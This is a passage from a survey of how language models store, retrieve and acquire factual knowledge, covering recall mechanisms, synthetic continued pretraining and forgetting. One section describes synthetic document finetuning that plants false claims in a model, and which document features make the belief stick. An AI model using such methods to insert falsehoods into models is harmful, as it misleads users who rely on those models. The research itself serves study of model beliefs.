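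The triple format increases the number of relations. "Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden" involves two cities and a distance, but a triple has room for only a subject and an object. GPT-5.1 put Dresden in the relation's name, writing (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), so every other city used this way needs its own relation. A designer could replace many of version 2.0's 207,600 relations with a single relation between two cities and a distance. The number also depends on the similarity threshold at which the program merges relations. A lower threshold would have left fewer relations in version 1 but caused more mistakes like merging "founder" with "founder of".

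Ghosh and colleagues examined how GPT-4.1 had classified its own knowledge, and the scheme fitted the contents badly. The top-level categories included science, technology, engineering and mathematics alongside the arts and humanities, but in a sample of 1,000 entities, 84% fell under the arts and humanities and only 0.2% under science.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) removed the triple format by having models write encyclopedia articles and follow the links in them, again starting from Vannevar Bush. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million articles. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, that page supported 68.4% of the claims checked, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the rest. GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had only 7.3% of their subjects in common, so one model's crawl is a poor guide to which subjects another would write about. This low overlap shows that models also diverge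 without triples, although articles impose a format of their own.

Giordano and Razniewski tested the effect of a schema most directly, giving three models both the open GPTKB prompt and prompts based on the schemas of Wikidata and Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. The schemas made the models' statements more accurate but reduced their coverage. With Schema.org and a fixed list of relations, the sources supported 77.3% of GPT-5.4's triples, but these covered only 11.7% of the facts in the sources. Dropping the list while keeping the rest of the schema restored much of the coverage with a modest loss of accuracy. How much coverage is lost depends on which relations are on the list, and GPT-5.4 had compiled the lists itself by naming popular ones. The wording of an open prompt can matter as much. Llama 4 Scout's F1 rose from 0.112 with the GPTKB prompt to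 0.191 with the prompt from Cohen and colleagues' earlier crawl.

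## How does a transformer represent and look up a relation?

GPTKB shows which triples a model can produce, but the model's weights contain no list of triples. Researchers have therefore followed single prompts through the network to see where the answer comes from. For example, the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" gives a subject and a relation, and a model that has learned the fact continues with "trumpet".

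### From "Davis" to "trumpet"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts of this kind in each of two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and found that recall usually takes three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden state of "Davis", the last token of the name, fills up with information about the man, such as his instrument and his birthplace.
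2. Information about the relation, "plays the", reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In later layers, attention at the last position reads the hidden state of "Davis" and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

To check the first step, they converted the hidden state of the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary, as a model does with its final hidden state. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off several consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention at the same token cut it by less than 30%.

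Blocking the last position from attending to the subject over several neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% when the blocked layers were in the middle and upper part of the model. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

Attention usually performs the third step. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top-ranked token was the model's final answer. MLP layers did this for 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked token from there. Attention also seems to store some facts. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel units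 in an attention layer) already linked the subject to the answer.

Other heads, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls "relation heads", attend mainly to the relation and favour its typical answers whoever the subject is. After "plays the", such a head would make every common instrument more likely. This may partly explain why Cao and colleagues found that hiding the subject often changed BERT's predictions so little, although *Summing Up the Facts* studied a different kind of model. Relation heads may also depend more on the subject in larger models.

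### MLP layers as key-value memories

The early MLP layers add most of the information about Miles Davis. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are learned vectors, and f is a function that sets negative numbers to zero or close to it. Each kᵢ works like a key. If x matches it well, f(x · kᵢ) is large and the layer adds a lot of the corresponding value vᵢ to its output. The number f(x · kᵢ) is the activation of neuron i. The trainable memory layers of Berges and colleagues work in much the same way.

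In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each of 160 keys, and graduate students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Lower layers mostly detected particular words and higher layers detected topics.

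The values were harder to interpret. For each value, consider the example that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers, the value's top-ranked token matched the word following that example up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare, and in the lower layers such matches almost never occurred.

A single key and value also rarely determine the output. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and for at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The layer is a memory in that it matches patterns and returns vectors, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that each fact has its own slot.

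### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless tried to find the neurons responsible for particular facts in BERT-base. They gave each neuron the score

w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα,

where w̄ is its normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The formula turns the neuron up gradually from zero to its normal activation and adds up the effect on the answer. To exclude neurons that respond to wording, Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored highly on most of several prompts for the same fact.

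This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons picked only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons contribute to the answer. The small number of neurons is much weaker evidence that facts are stored in a few places, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average was between two and five neurons. Most of the answer's probability also remained after the 29% drop.

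The same method also finds neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plurals "these" and "those". They call the idea of knowledge neurons "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Their result shows that the method doesn't pick out a special kind of neuron for facts, but the same MLP layers could still store both facts and grammar.

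### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most to an answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Miles Davis", which makes "trumpet" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved hidden state and let the model compute the rest.

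If P is the probability of the right answer in the normal run, P* in the noisy run and P*ₕ after restoring the hidden state h, then

total effect = P − P*
indirect effect of h = P*ₕ − P*.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Restoring only the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring the output of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention layers recovered only 1.6.

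Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They tested this with ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one of these MLP layers. However, the layer that matters most in causal tracing is not necessarily the best one to edit.

A large effect at layer 15 doesn't by itself show that the fact is stored there, because the hidden state also contains everything that earlier layers added. The separate results for MLP layers help, but the studies still disagree about location. Meng and colleagues emphasise the middle layers, Geva and colleagues (2023) emphasise earlier ones, and Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons near the top of BERT. Part of this disagreement may arise because Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where BERT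 produces its answer, while the other two studies examined the subject's name.

### A relation as a linear map

These experiments suggest where recall happens, but not how the model calculates "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simple formula could replace much of that calculation.

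Let s be the hidden state of "Davis" at a middle layer, and o the final hidden state at the last position, from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, the layers in between compute some complicated function o = F(s). Close to any particular point s₀, a smooth function is nearly linear:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀].

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂F/∂s. It gives the change in each number in o for a small change in each number in s. Normally this approximation works only near s₀. Hernandez and colleagues proposed that, for a given relation, roughly the same J and the same constant term would work for all subjects. They computed both for eight example subjects and took the averages:

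W_r = mean of Jᵢ
b_r = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].

The averaged matrix underestimated how much o changes, which they attribute to the way a transformer rescales its vectors. They corrected for this by multiplying it by a constant β, greater than 1 and the same for all relations in a model. The result is a linear relational embedding:

o ≈ βW_r s + b_r.

For "plays the instrument", a single W_r and b_r should turn Miles Davis into "trumpet" and the tuba player Carol Jantsch into "tuba". Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula in two ways:

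- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same first token.
- Causality is the share of cases in which the formula can be run backwards to change the model's answer. To replace "trumpet" with "guitar", they take the final hidden state o′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens. They then add Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o) to the hidden state of "Davis" and check whether the model now predicts "guitar". (In practice they use an approximate inverse.)

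The study tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and gender stereotypes, and counted only cases the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, 48% of the relations had a map that worked for most subjects. Causality was usually higher than faithfulness, so even an imperfect map could often be used to find a change that produced the intended answer. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts.

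Linear maps failed for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Linear maps did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

Decoding factual relations also depends heavily on the constant term b_r. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed b_r and β and tested W_r s alone. Faithfulness fell only from 95% to 90% for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, but from 61% to 40% for other relations, including encyclopedic facts. Since b_r is the same for every subject, it probably helps by favouring the relation's typical answers, much as relation heads do.

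The maps can also reveal a fact that the model fails to produce. Hernandez and colleagues wrote twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. On prompts like this, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but applying the relation's map to the hidden states for the subject ranked it first 54% of the time. The distracting words changed the output without removing the fact from the hidden state. This may also be true of some of the errors that Kassner and Schütze produced in BERT with misleading words.

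### One map for several relations

If each relation had its own map, a model would contain something like a schema's list of relations. In GPT-J, each map's matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 such matrices have about 788 million entries in total. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) replaced all 47 maps with a single module that had under a million parameters and produced more correct answers.

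Their module first compresses the vectors for the subject, relation and object, then combines them in a small three-way table. For example, compressing them to 100, 8 and 100 numbers takes

4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 ≈ 932,000

parameters. The comparison flatters the module, because Christ and colleagues trained it directly on the right answers, whereas Hernandez and colleagues' method takes each map from eight examples. On new subjects the gains were modest. In a larger set of 79 relations, the module got 42% right, against 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. The result shows that a small shared module can do similar work, which is weaker than showing that the original matrices contain almost nothing distinctive.

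The stronger evidence comes from applying one relation's map to another relation's subjects. Three relations link a gender to a personal characteristic, a university degree or an occupation. Each of their maps worked about 65% of the time on each of the three, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Relations whose answers are countries formed another such group. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "strongest" starts with the same token as "strong".

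Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a coarse property, such as "country", instead of computing a specific relation. If the model had separate operators for the country of a landmark and the country of a dish, we would not expect the landmark operator to work on dishes. It can work if the hidden states of landmarks and dishes encode country in a similar way and the map reads that property. Such a map could not distinguish Ronaldo's country of birth from the country where he worked in 2020, so the model would need another way to separate them.

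This picture is coarser than a knowledge base, which keeps "born in" and "employed by" separate even if both lead to the same place. But the overlap depends on which relations the researchers include, and Christ and colleagues built the 79-relation set to contain related ones. Most maps still worked best on their own relation. Their conclusion also covers only what a linear map can capture, which excludes most of what GPT-J does when it names a chief executive.

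### Two accounts of storage

The matching of keys and values suggests that a model stores facts as associations in its weights. In the simplest version of this account, every entity u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), nearly perpendicular to all the others. A matrix W stores the known pairs (a, b), and the score for linking u to v is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ.

Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the score is high only if (u, v) is one of the stored pairs. The vectors themselves contain no information about who is related to whom.

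Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast this with geometric memory, in which training arranges the vectors so that related entities are close together. In its simplest form the score is

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v),

which can be high even for two entities that never appeared together in training, if a chain of other entities connects them.

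The test of the two accounts used invented networks in which many separate chains of entities lead out from one central point. Transformers memorised every pair of neighbours, in both directions. For three-quarters of the chains, they also learned to name the first entity when given the last. They were then tested on the remaining chains. With purely associative memory, a model would have to work back one link at a time, and learning to do this from the final answer alone should be extremely hard. Yet the models reached up to 100% accuracy on networks of as many as 50,000 entities.

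The first and last entities of a chain had similar vectors, so the model could choose the closest match instead of searching through up to ten links. This geometric pattern appeared even when the researchers trained a model only on pairs of neighbours, and it is unclear why. The same models can also store the pairs associatively. Small networks learned to do so in about two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometric pattern.

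Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, developed the geometric account for facts with several relations. Suppose there are N subjects and R relations, and each subject has one answer per relation. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if its vectors have

d = O(R log N)

dimensions, meaning that d grows no faster than R log N, apart from a constant factor. In their construction, each subject's vector is a stack of R blocks, one for each answer. A block needs only about log N numbers to distinguish N possible answers. The MLP layer stores none of the facts and just selects the block that matches the relation in the prompt.

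The table of N subject vectors still needs on the order of NR log N numbers, which is more storage than the formula suggests. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this total is similar to that of the associative account. The advantage is that the attention and MLP layers can be small.

When they trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, the models could memorise 16 relations with 128-dimensional vectors. With the subjects' vectors frozen at random values, which forces the model to store facts elsewhere, they needed at least 512 dimensions. To check what the MLP layer had learned, the researchers ran a freeze-and-swap test:

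1. Train the model, and for each relation find a linear map that reads the answer from the subject's vector.
2. Freeze the model and invent a completely new set of random facts.
3. Calculate new subject vectors from which the same linear maps read the new answers.
4. Ask the model about the new facts without further training.

The frozen MLP layer answered many of the new questions correctly, although it had never processed these facts in training. This is strong evidence that it selects answers from the subject's vector instead of storing them. The errors made by models with too few dimensions also fit this explanation. In about 80% of these errors, the model gave a fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if it had completed "Miles Davis plays the" with his birthplace.

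It is less clear how real models select answers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models, with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters, to predict an answer from the subject's hidden state. In the three models tested on facts from T-REx, the collection behind most of LAMA, the probes ranked the right answer first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network. These results are correlational, so they don't show that the models select answers as the one-layer model does.

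The one-layer theory also treats each subject as a single token and each relation as random and unrelated to the others. But "Miles Davis" takes at least two tokens, so no single input vector can store his facts, and the early layers have to assemble the information. Both accounts may be partly right. Early MLP layers could use associations to build a structured hidden state, from which later layers select the answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of storage in a network with many layers.

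### Facts that take several steps

Some questions combine facts, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" A model answering in a single pass must find the birthplace and then look up its calling code. This may be hard because of the order of steps in the recall pathway. Early layers gather facts about Kahlo, but her birthplace may become available only after the layers that would normally gather facts about a place. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe earlier results on such questions as limited or mixed. Models have succeeded with invented facts, but only with very long training, huge amounts of data, or practice on easier examples first.

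Following a chain of relations is still difficult, despite the success on chains of entities. Closeness between two vectors can show that entities are connected, but finding "the mother of his wife" or "the wife of his mother's brother" requires following particular relations in a particular order. With R relations and k steps, each subject has Rᵏ possible questions, so ten relations and three steps give 1,000.

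Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model answering all such questions in one pass must have either a great deal of information in its attention and MLP weights or very large vectors. They also showed how to build models of both kinds, and a much smaller one that writes down each intermediate answer:

| Method | Layers | Vector dimensions | Width of the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, facts in the MLP layers | k | O(k + log N + log R) | O(NR) |
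| One pass, all answers in the subject's vector | k | O(Rᵏ log N + k) | O(Rᵏ log N) |
| Written steps | 1 | O(R log N + k) | O(R log N) |

Written steps help because the intermediate answer returns to the model as input. Once the model has written the name of Kahlo's birthplace, it can look up that name's vector and the facts stored in it, so each step is as easy as answering a question about a single fact. The proof assumes random facts and no errors, so it doesn't set a limit on how often a real model can answer a two-step question in one pass. Some of the combined answers may also appear in a real model's training text.

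Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this could also help explain why thinking improves recall of single facts. It fits the example of the kings of Nepal, since each written name gives the model access to more facts, but it does not explain why filler text helps, since that text contains no names.

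## How can new knowledge be added by further training?

Early methods for adding facts to a language model took the facts from knowledge bases. ERNIE and KnowBert, two extensions of BERT from 2019, mixed a precomputed vector for each entity into the hidden states of the words that named it. Other researchers turned triples into sentences and trained on those. K-Adapter kept the original weights fixed and trained small added layers, called adapters, for instance to predict which relation holds between two entities in a sentence.

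All of these methods could add only what someone had already put into a structured form. A company's contracts and last month's news have no triples until someone extracts them, and much of their content wouldn't fit into triples. Larger models were also learning many of the same facts from plain text, as T5's results had shown. This is probably why most recent work uses continued pretraining, in which a finished model is trained further to predict the next word in new text, with no list of entities or relations.

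### Why one wording is not enough

Training a model on a document is a poor way to teach it the contents because, as in the capacity experiments, a model that reads each fact in only one wording can often recite it but not use it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li investigated the reason in a 2023 paper. They trained a small model on biographies giving six details about each of 100,000 invented people. After 540 passes through the biographies, the model predicted the start of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

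| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the facts always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed with one biography per person. The original model had partial success only with birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name. It got 33% of them right.

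Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. When each person had a single biography, the classifier for employers was right only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had apparently linked "Meta" to the details that came before it instead of to Anya, so a question that gives only her name doesn't retrieve her employer. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six details almost perfectly right after the person's name, which is where the recall pathway needs them.

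Practice questions also help if they are mixed into the original training. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Training on several differently worded biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. This suggests that a pretrained model, which has seen many people described in many ways, should learn a new biography more easily than these models did.

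### Rewriting a small library

Even so, a pretrained model learns little from training on a small set of documents in their original form. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books from the reading test QuALITY, about 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B answered 39.49% of 4,609 four-choice questions about them correctly before training on the texts, and did worse afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection harmed the model's general English, and that the texts expressed each fact in too few ways.

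Their method, EntiGraph, has a stronger model write more text about the same facts:

1. GPT-4 Turbo lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts.
2. It receives the document again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they are related. It repeats this for other pairs and triplets.
3. The researchers train the smaller model on the results, with some general web text mixed in.

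Like a knowledge base, EntiGraph links entities to one another, but it has no schema, because GPT-4 describes each link in whatever words fit. The process turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on the result raised accuracy to 56.22%. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of percentage points. Simple paraphrases helped less as their number grew, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

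It may seem odd that text with no new information can teach a model more. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a document links A to B and B to C, and training on it teaches only those two links. A text about A and C then states a third link that was only implied before. After t such texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is about

p + C (1 − Σₖ μ(k) (1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

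where p is the share stated in the source and C depends on how many pairs a chain of links connects. The terms μ(k) and aₖ describe what share of the pairs the new texts cover at each speed. Growth is fast at first, then roughly logarithmic, and finally stops, because no amount of rewriting can add a fact that doesn't follow from the source. The formula fits the measured curve closely, although a sum of this kind is flexible enough to fit many rising curves.

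Later methods changed how the texts are written. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own study strategies for each document and then apply them. Their 8-billion-parameter models scored 66% on SimpleQA questions answerable from Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that models of this size often miss such facts because ordinary training didn't teach them well, rather than because the models lack the capacity to store them.

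Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, replaced the multi-step methods with seven fixed prompts. These ask a model to explain the key concepts, draw a mind map, work out implications, write demanding questions with answers, invent a case study, write a discussion between two readers, and explain the text as a teacher would. The table gives the percentage of questions that each trained model answered without the documents:

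| Test | Model trained | Synthetic tokens | Before | EntiGraph | Active Reading | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (200 passages) | Qwen2.5-7B | 120 million | 31.3 | – | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| QuALITY (265 texts) | Llama 3 8B | 455 million | 39.3 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG (609 articles) | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 million | 60.9 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| MultiHop-RAG (609 articles) | Llama 3 8B | 15 million | 73.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 88.4 |

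SPA came first each time, but some of its leads are too small to mean much. On QuALITY, it beat EntiGraph by 0.8 points, which chance could easily produce with 4,609 questions. That comparison also used different models to generate the texts, GPT-4 Turbo for EntiGraph and the open model gpt-oss-120b for SPA. Tang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was worse at generating texts for this purpose, so SPA's prompts may be better than the margin suggests, but they did not test this by running EntiGraph with gpt-oss-120b on QuALITY.

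The quality of the model that writes the training texts matters a lot. With GPT-4o as the writer, SPA reached 55.5% on QuALITY with 27 million tokens, while gpt-oss-120b needed 455 million to reach 57.0%. But a stronger writer isn't always necessary. On SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B wrote all its own training texts and reached 86.9% with rephrasing alone. Paraphrases may be enough there because SQuAD's passages are short and its questions direct, whereas QuALITY's questions are about long texts and often depend on connections that a paraphrase leaves implicit.

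Training on more text can stop a model from relying on the words just before a fact, and so can corrupting those words. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the input during training, for instance by masking parts of it, while the model still has to predict the original next token. On a dataset about companies, this method scored 26.8 with the original documents alone, compared with 22.4 for ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text and 24.5 for five times as much EntiGraph text. All three scores are low, but the method needs no extra text, and adding paraphrases improved it further.

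Most of these tests can't fully separate what a model has just learned from what it knew before. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, avoided this problem by using Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose original training text all dates from before 1931. They tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about people and events from the 1930s to the 2020s. AI systems wrote separate training questions from Wikipedia summaries. A frozen copy of Talkie answered these questions with access to the summaries, and the trained copy learned to match those answers without access to them.

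Talkie's accuracy on the later facts rose from 39.1% to an average of 60.6% after training on questions written by Kimi-3, the best system. Data that people selected with keywords and rules raised it to 48.4%, but this is a weak baseline because those people had no language model to help them write the data. In its best run, Kimi-3 switched from ten different questions per source to five questions and a paraphrase of each, and accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. This is consistent with the experiment on biographies, although other changes may have contributed to the gain.

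### Training compared with retrieval

A user who has the documents could also let the model look things up in them. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on QuALITY. Retrieval raised Llama 3 8B, without further training, from 39.49% to 60.35%. EntiGraph raised it to 56.22%, about 80% of that improvement, and training and retrieval together scored 62.60%. Retrieval was easy on this test, because the right article was among the top results 99.6% of the time. On SQuAD, Tang and colleagues gave the correct passages to Qwen2.5-7B without further training, and it scored 91.4%, almost the same as SPA's 91.3% without the passages. SPA needed 4,000 times as much text as the passages contained to reach that score.

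Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, were able to beat retrieval on QuALITY by training on synthetic documents and synthetic questions together. With either kind alone, Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving before it caught up. With equal amounts of both, written with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it reached 67.0% after 700 million tokens, against 65.3% for retrieval. It reached 68.2% when each document also had to focus on a particular question, a step that made the documents more varied. The full method gave these results:

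| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (4,609 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (400 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench (150 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

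Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but FinanceBench has too few questions for either of its results to be reliable. The trained models with retrieval beat retrieval alone in every case, by 1.4 to 10.3 points, which is a more convincing finding.

The comparison also favours training in one respect, because the trained models had practised on huge numbers of questions with explained answers and the models in the retrieval baseline had not. Han and colleagues found that even practice questions on another subject, the medical records in LongHealth, made training on the QuALITY documents more effective, apparently because they taught the model how to recall facts in general. Questions about the QuALITY texts worked better still, so they taught facts as well. A fairer baseline would give the retrieval model the same practice on unrelated documents.

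Han and colleagues estimate that generating 700 million synthetic tokens and training on them takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 18.5 hours on one H100 chip. This assumes that the chip runs at its peak speed, so the real time is probably several times longer. That is still a modest amount of computation, but it covers only about 1.6 million tokens of source text. At the same ratio, a company with 100 million tokens of documents would need 44 billion synthetic tokens and nearly 1,200 hours at peak speed. It would also have to train again when the documents changed, whereas with retrieval it would only need to add the new files. Because retrieval adds computation to every answer, training becomes more attractive for stable documents that people ask about very often.

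Larger models need less synthetic text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate that, on QuALITY, Qwen3 14B would need 102 times as much text as the original documents contain, and Qwen3 1.7B would need 813 times as much. They extrapolated both figures from shorter training runs. None of their models had more than 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how training on synthetic text would compare with retrieval for a leading commercial model.

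### Planting a single claim

Synthetic document finetuning applies the same idea to a single claim instead of a library. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, and researchers train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a version with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per claim. The claims were false, which makes it easy to tell what the training added. One was that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they actually rejected, and another was bad advice on baking cakes.

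*Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of the documents affect how strongly the trained model believes a claim. Belief was much stronger when Claude had revised the documents to agree with each other and state the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had far less effect, as did the standing of the people and institutions that made the claim in them. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief somewhat. Nothing in this process checks whether a claim is true, so an error that many web pages repeat consistently could presumably enter a model in the same way.

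A simpler option is to put the claim in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models trained on 10,000 documents per claim resisted a user's objections better than models given the claim in the prompt, even when the prompted models had been specially trained to believe what the prompt said. How deeply models absorb such claims is a separate question, which also applies to facts changed by editing.

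### What the model forgets

Adding knowledge can damage what is already there, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jang and colleagues measured it by dividing facts into three groups. Unchanging facts, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, should survive an update. Outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, should change. New facts, such as the winner of the 2020 election, were missing from the original text. The researchers trained a T5 model with 737 million parameters on 168 million tokens of recent news, four times over, and tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences. They summarised the trade-off as

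forgetting ratio = points lost on unchanging facts / (points gained on outdated facts + points gained on new facts).

Plain continued pretraining cost the model nearly half its score on unchanging facts, which gives a ratio of 11.3 / (8.6 + 1.9) = 1.08. The other methods in the table try to prevent this:

| Method | Unchanging | Outdated | New | Forgetting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | – |
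| Plain continued pretraining | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 1.08 |
| Regularisation: penalise large changes to the weights | 13.2 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Replay: mix in some of the original text | 13.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.74 |
| LoRA: freeze the weights and train small added matrices | 16.6 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter: freeze the weights and add two layers | 19.6 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Modular: freeze the encoder and add a small second one | 20.3 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 0.28 |

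Adding parameters worked best, so K-Adapter's design proved useful for plain text as well. However, it makes the model grow with each update, and the Modular version gained 36 million parameters every time. Repetition also did harm. Eight passes through a tenth of the news caused more forgetting than four passes through all of it, despite taking only a fifth as many training steps. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make small, frequent updates.

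Replay did worst in Jang and colleagues' experiment, yet Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both relied on it. It probably did worst there because the old text contained the facts that the news was meant to replace, while general web text contains little about the plots of QuALITY's stories. Replay may therefore suit adding new knowledge better than correcting old knowledge. Han and colleagues used 10% general web text for replay but left a closer study of forgetting to future work, so their comparison with retrieval doesn't account for what the models may have forgotten.

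A model with a lower score may still encode the facts but fail to recall them when completing a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Yuan and colleagues found little forgetting in Talkie, whose accuracy on facts from before 1931 was 47.8% before it learned from Kimi-3's questions and 48.7% afterward.

### Does learning new facts cause hallucination?

Developers usually finish a model by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers, some of which contain facts the model doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that learning such facts makes a model give more wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The paper uses "hallucination" only for these errors, though people often use the word for any invented statement.

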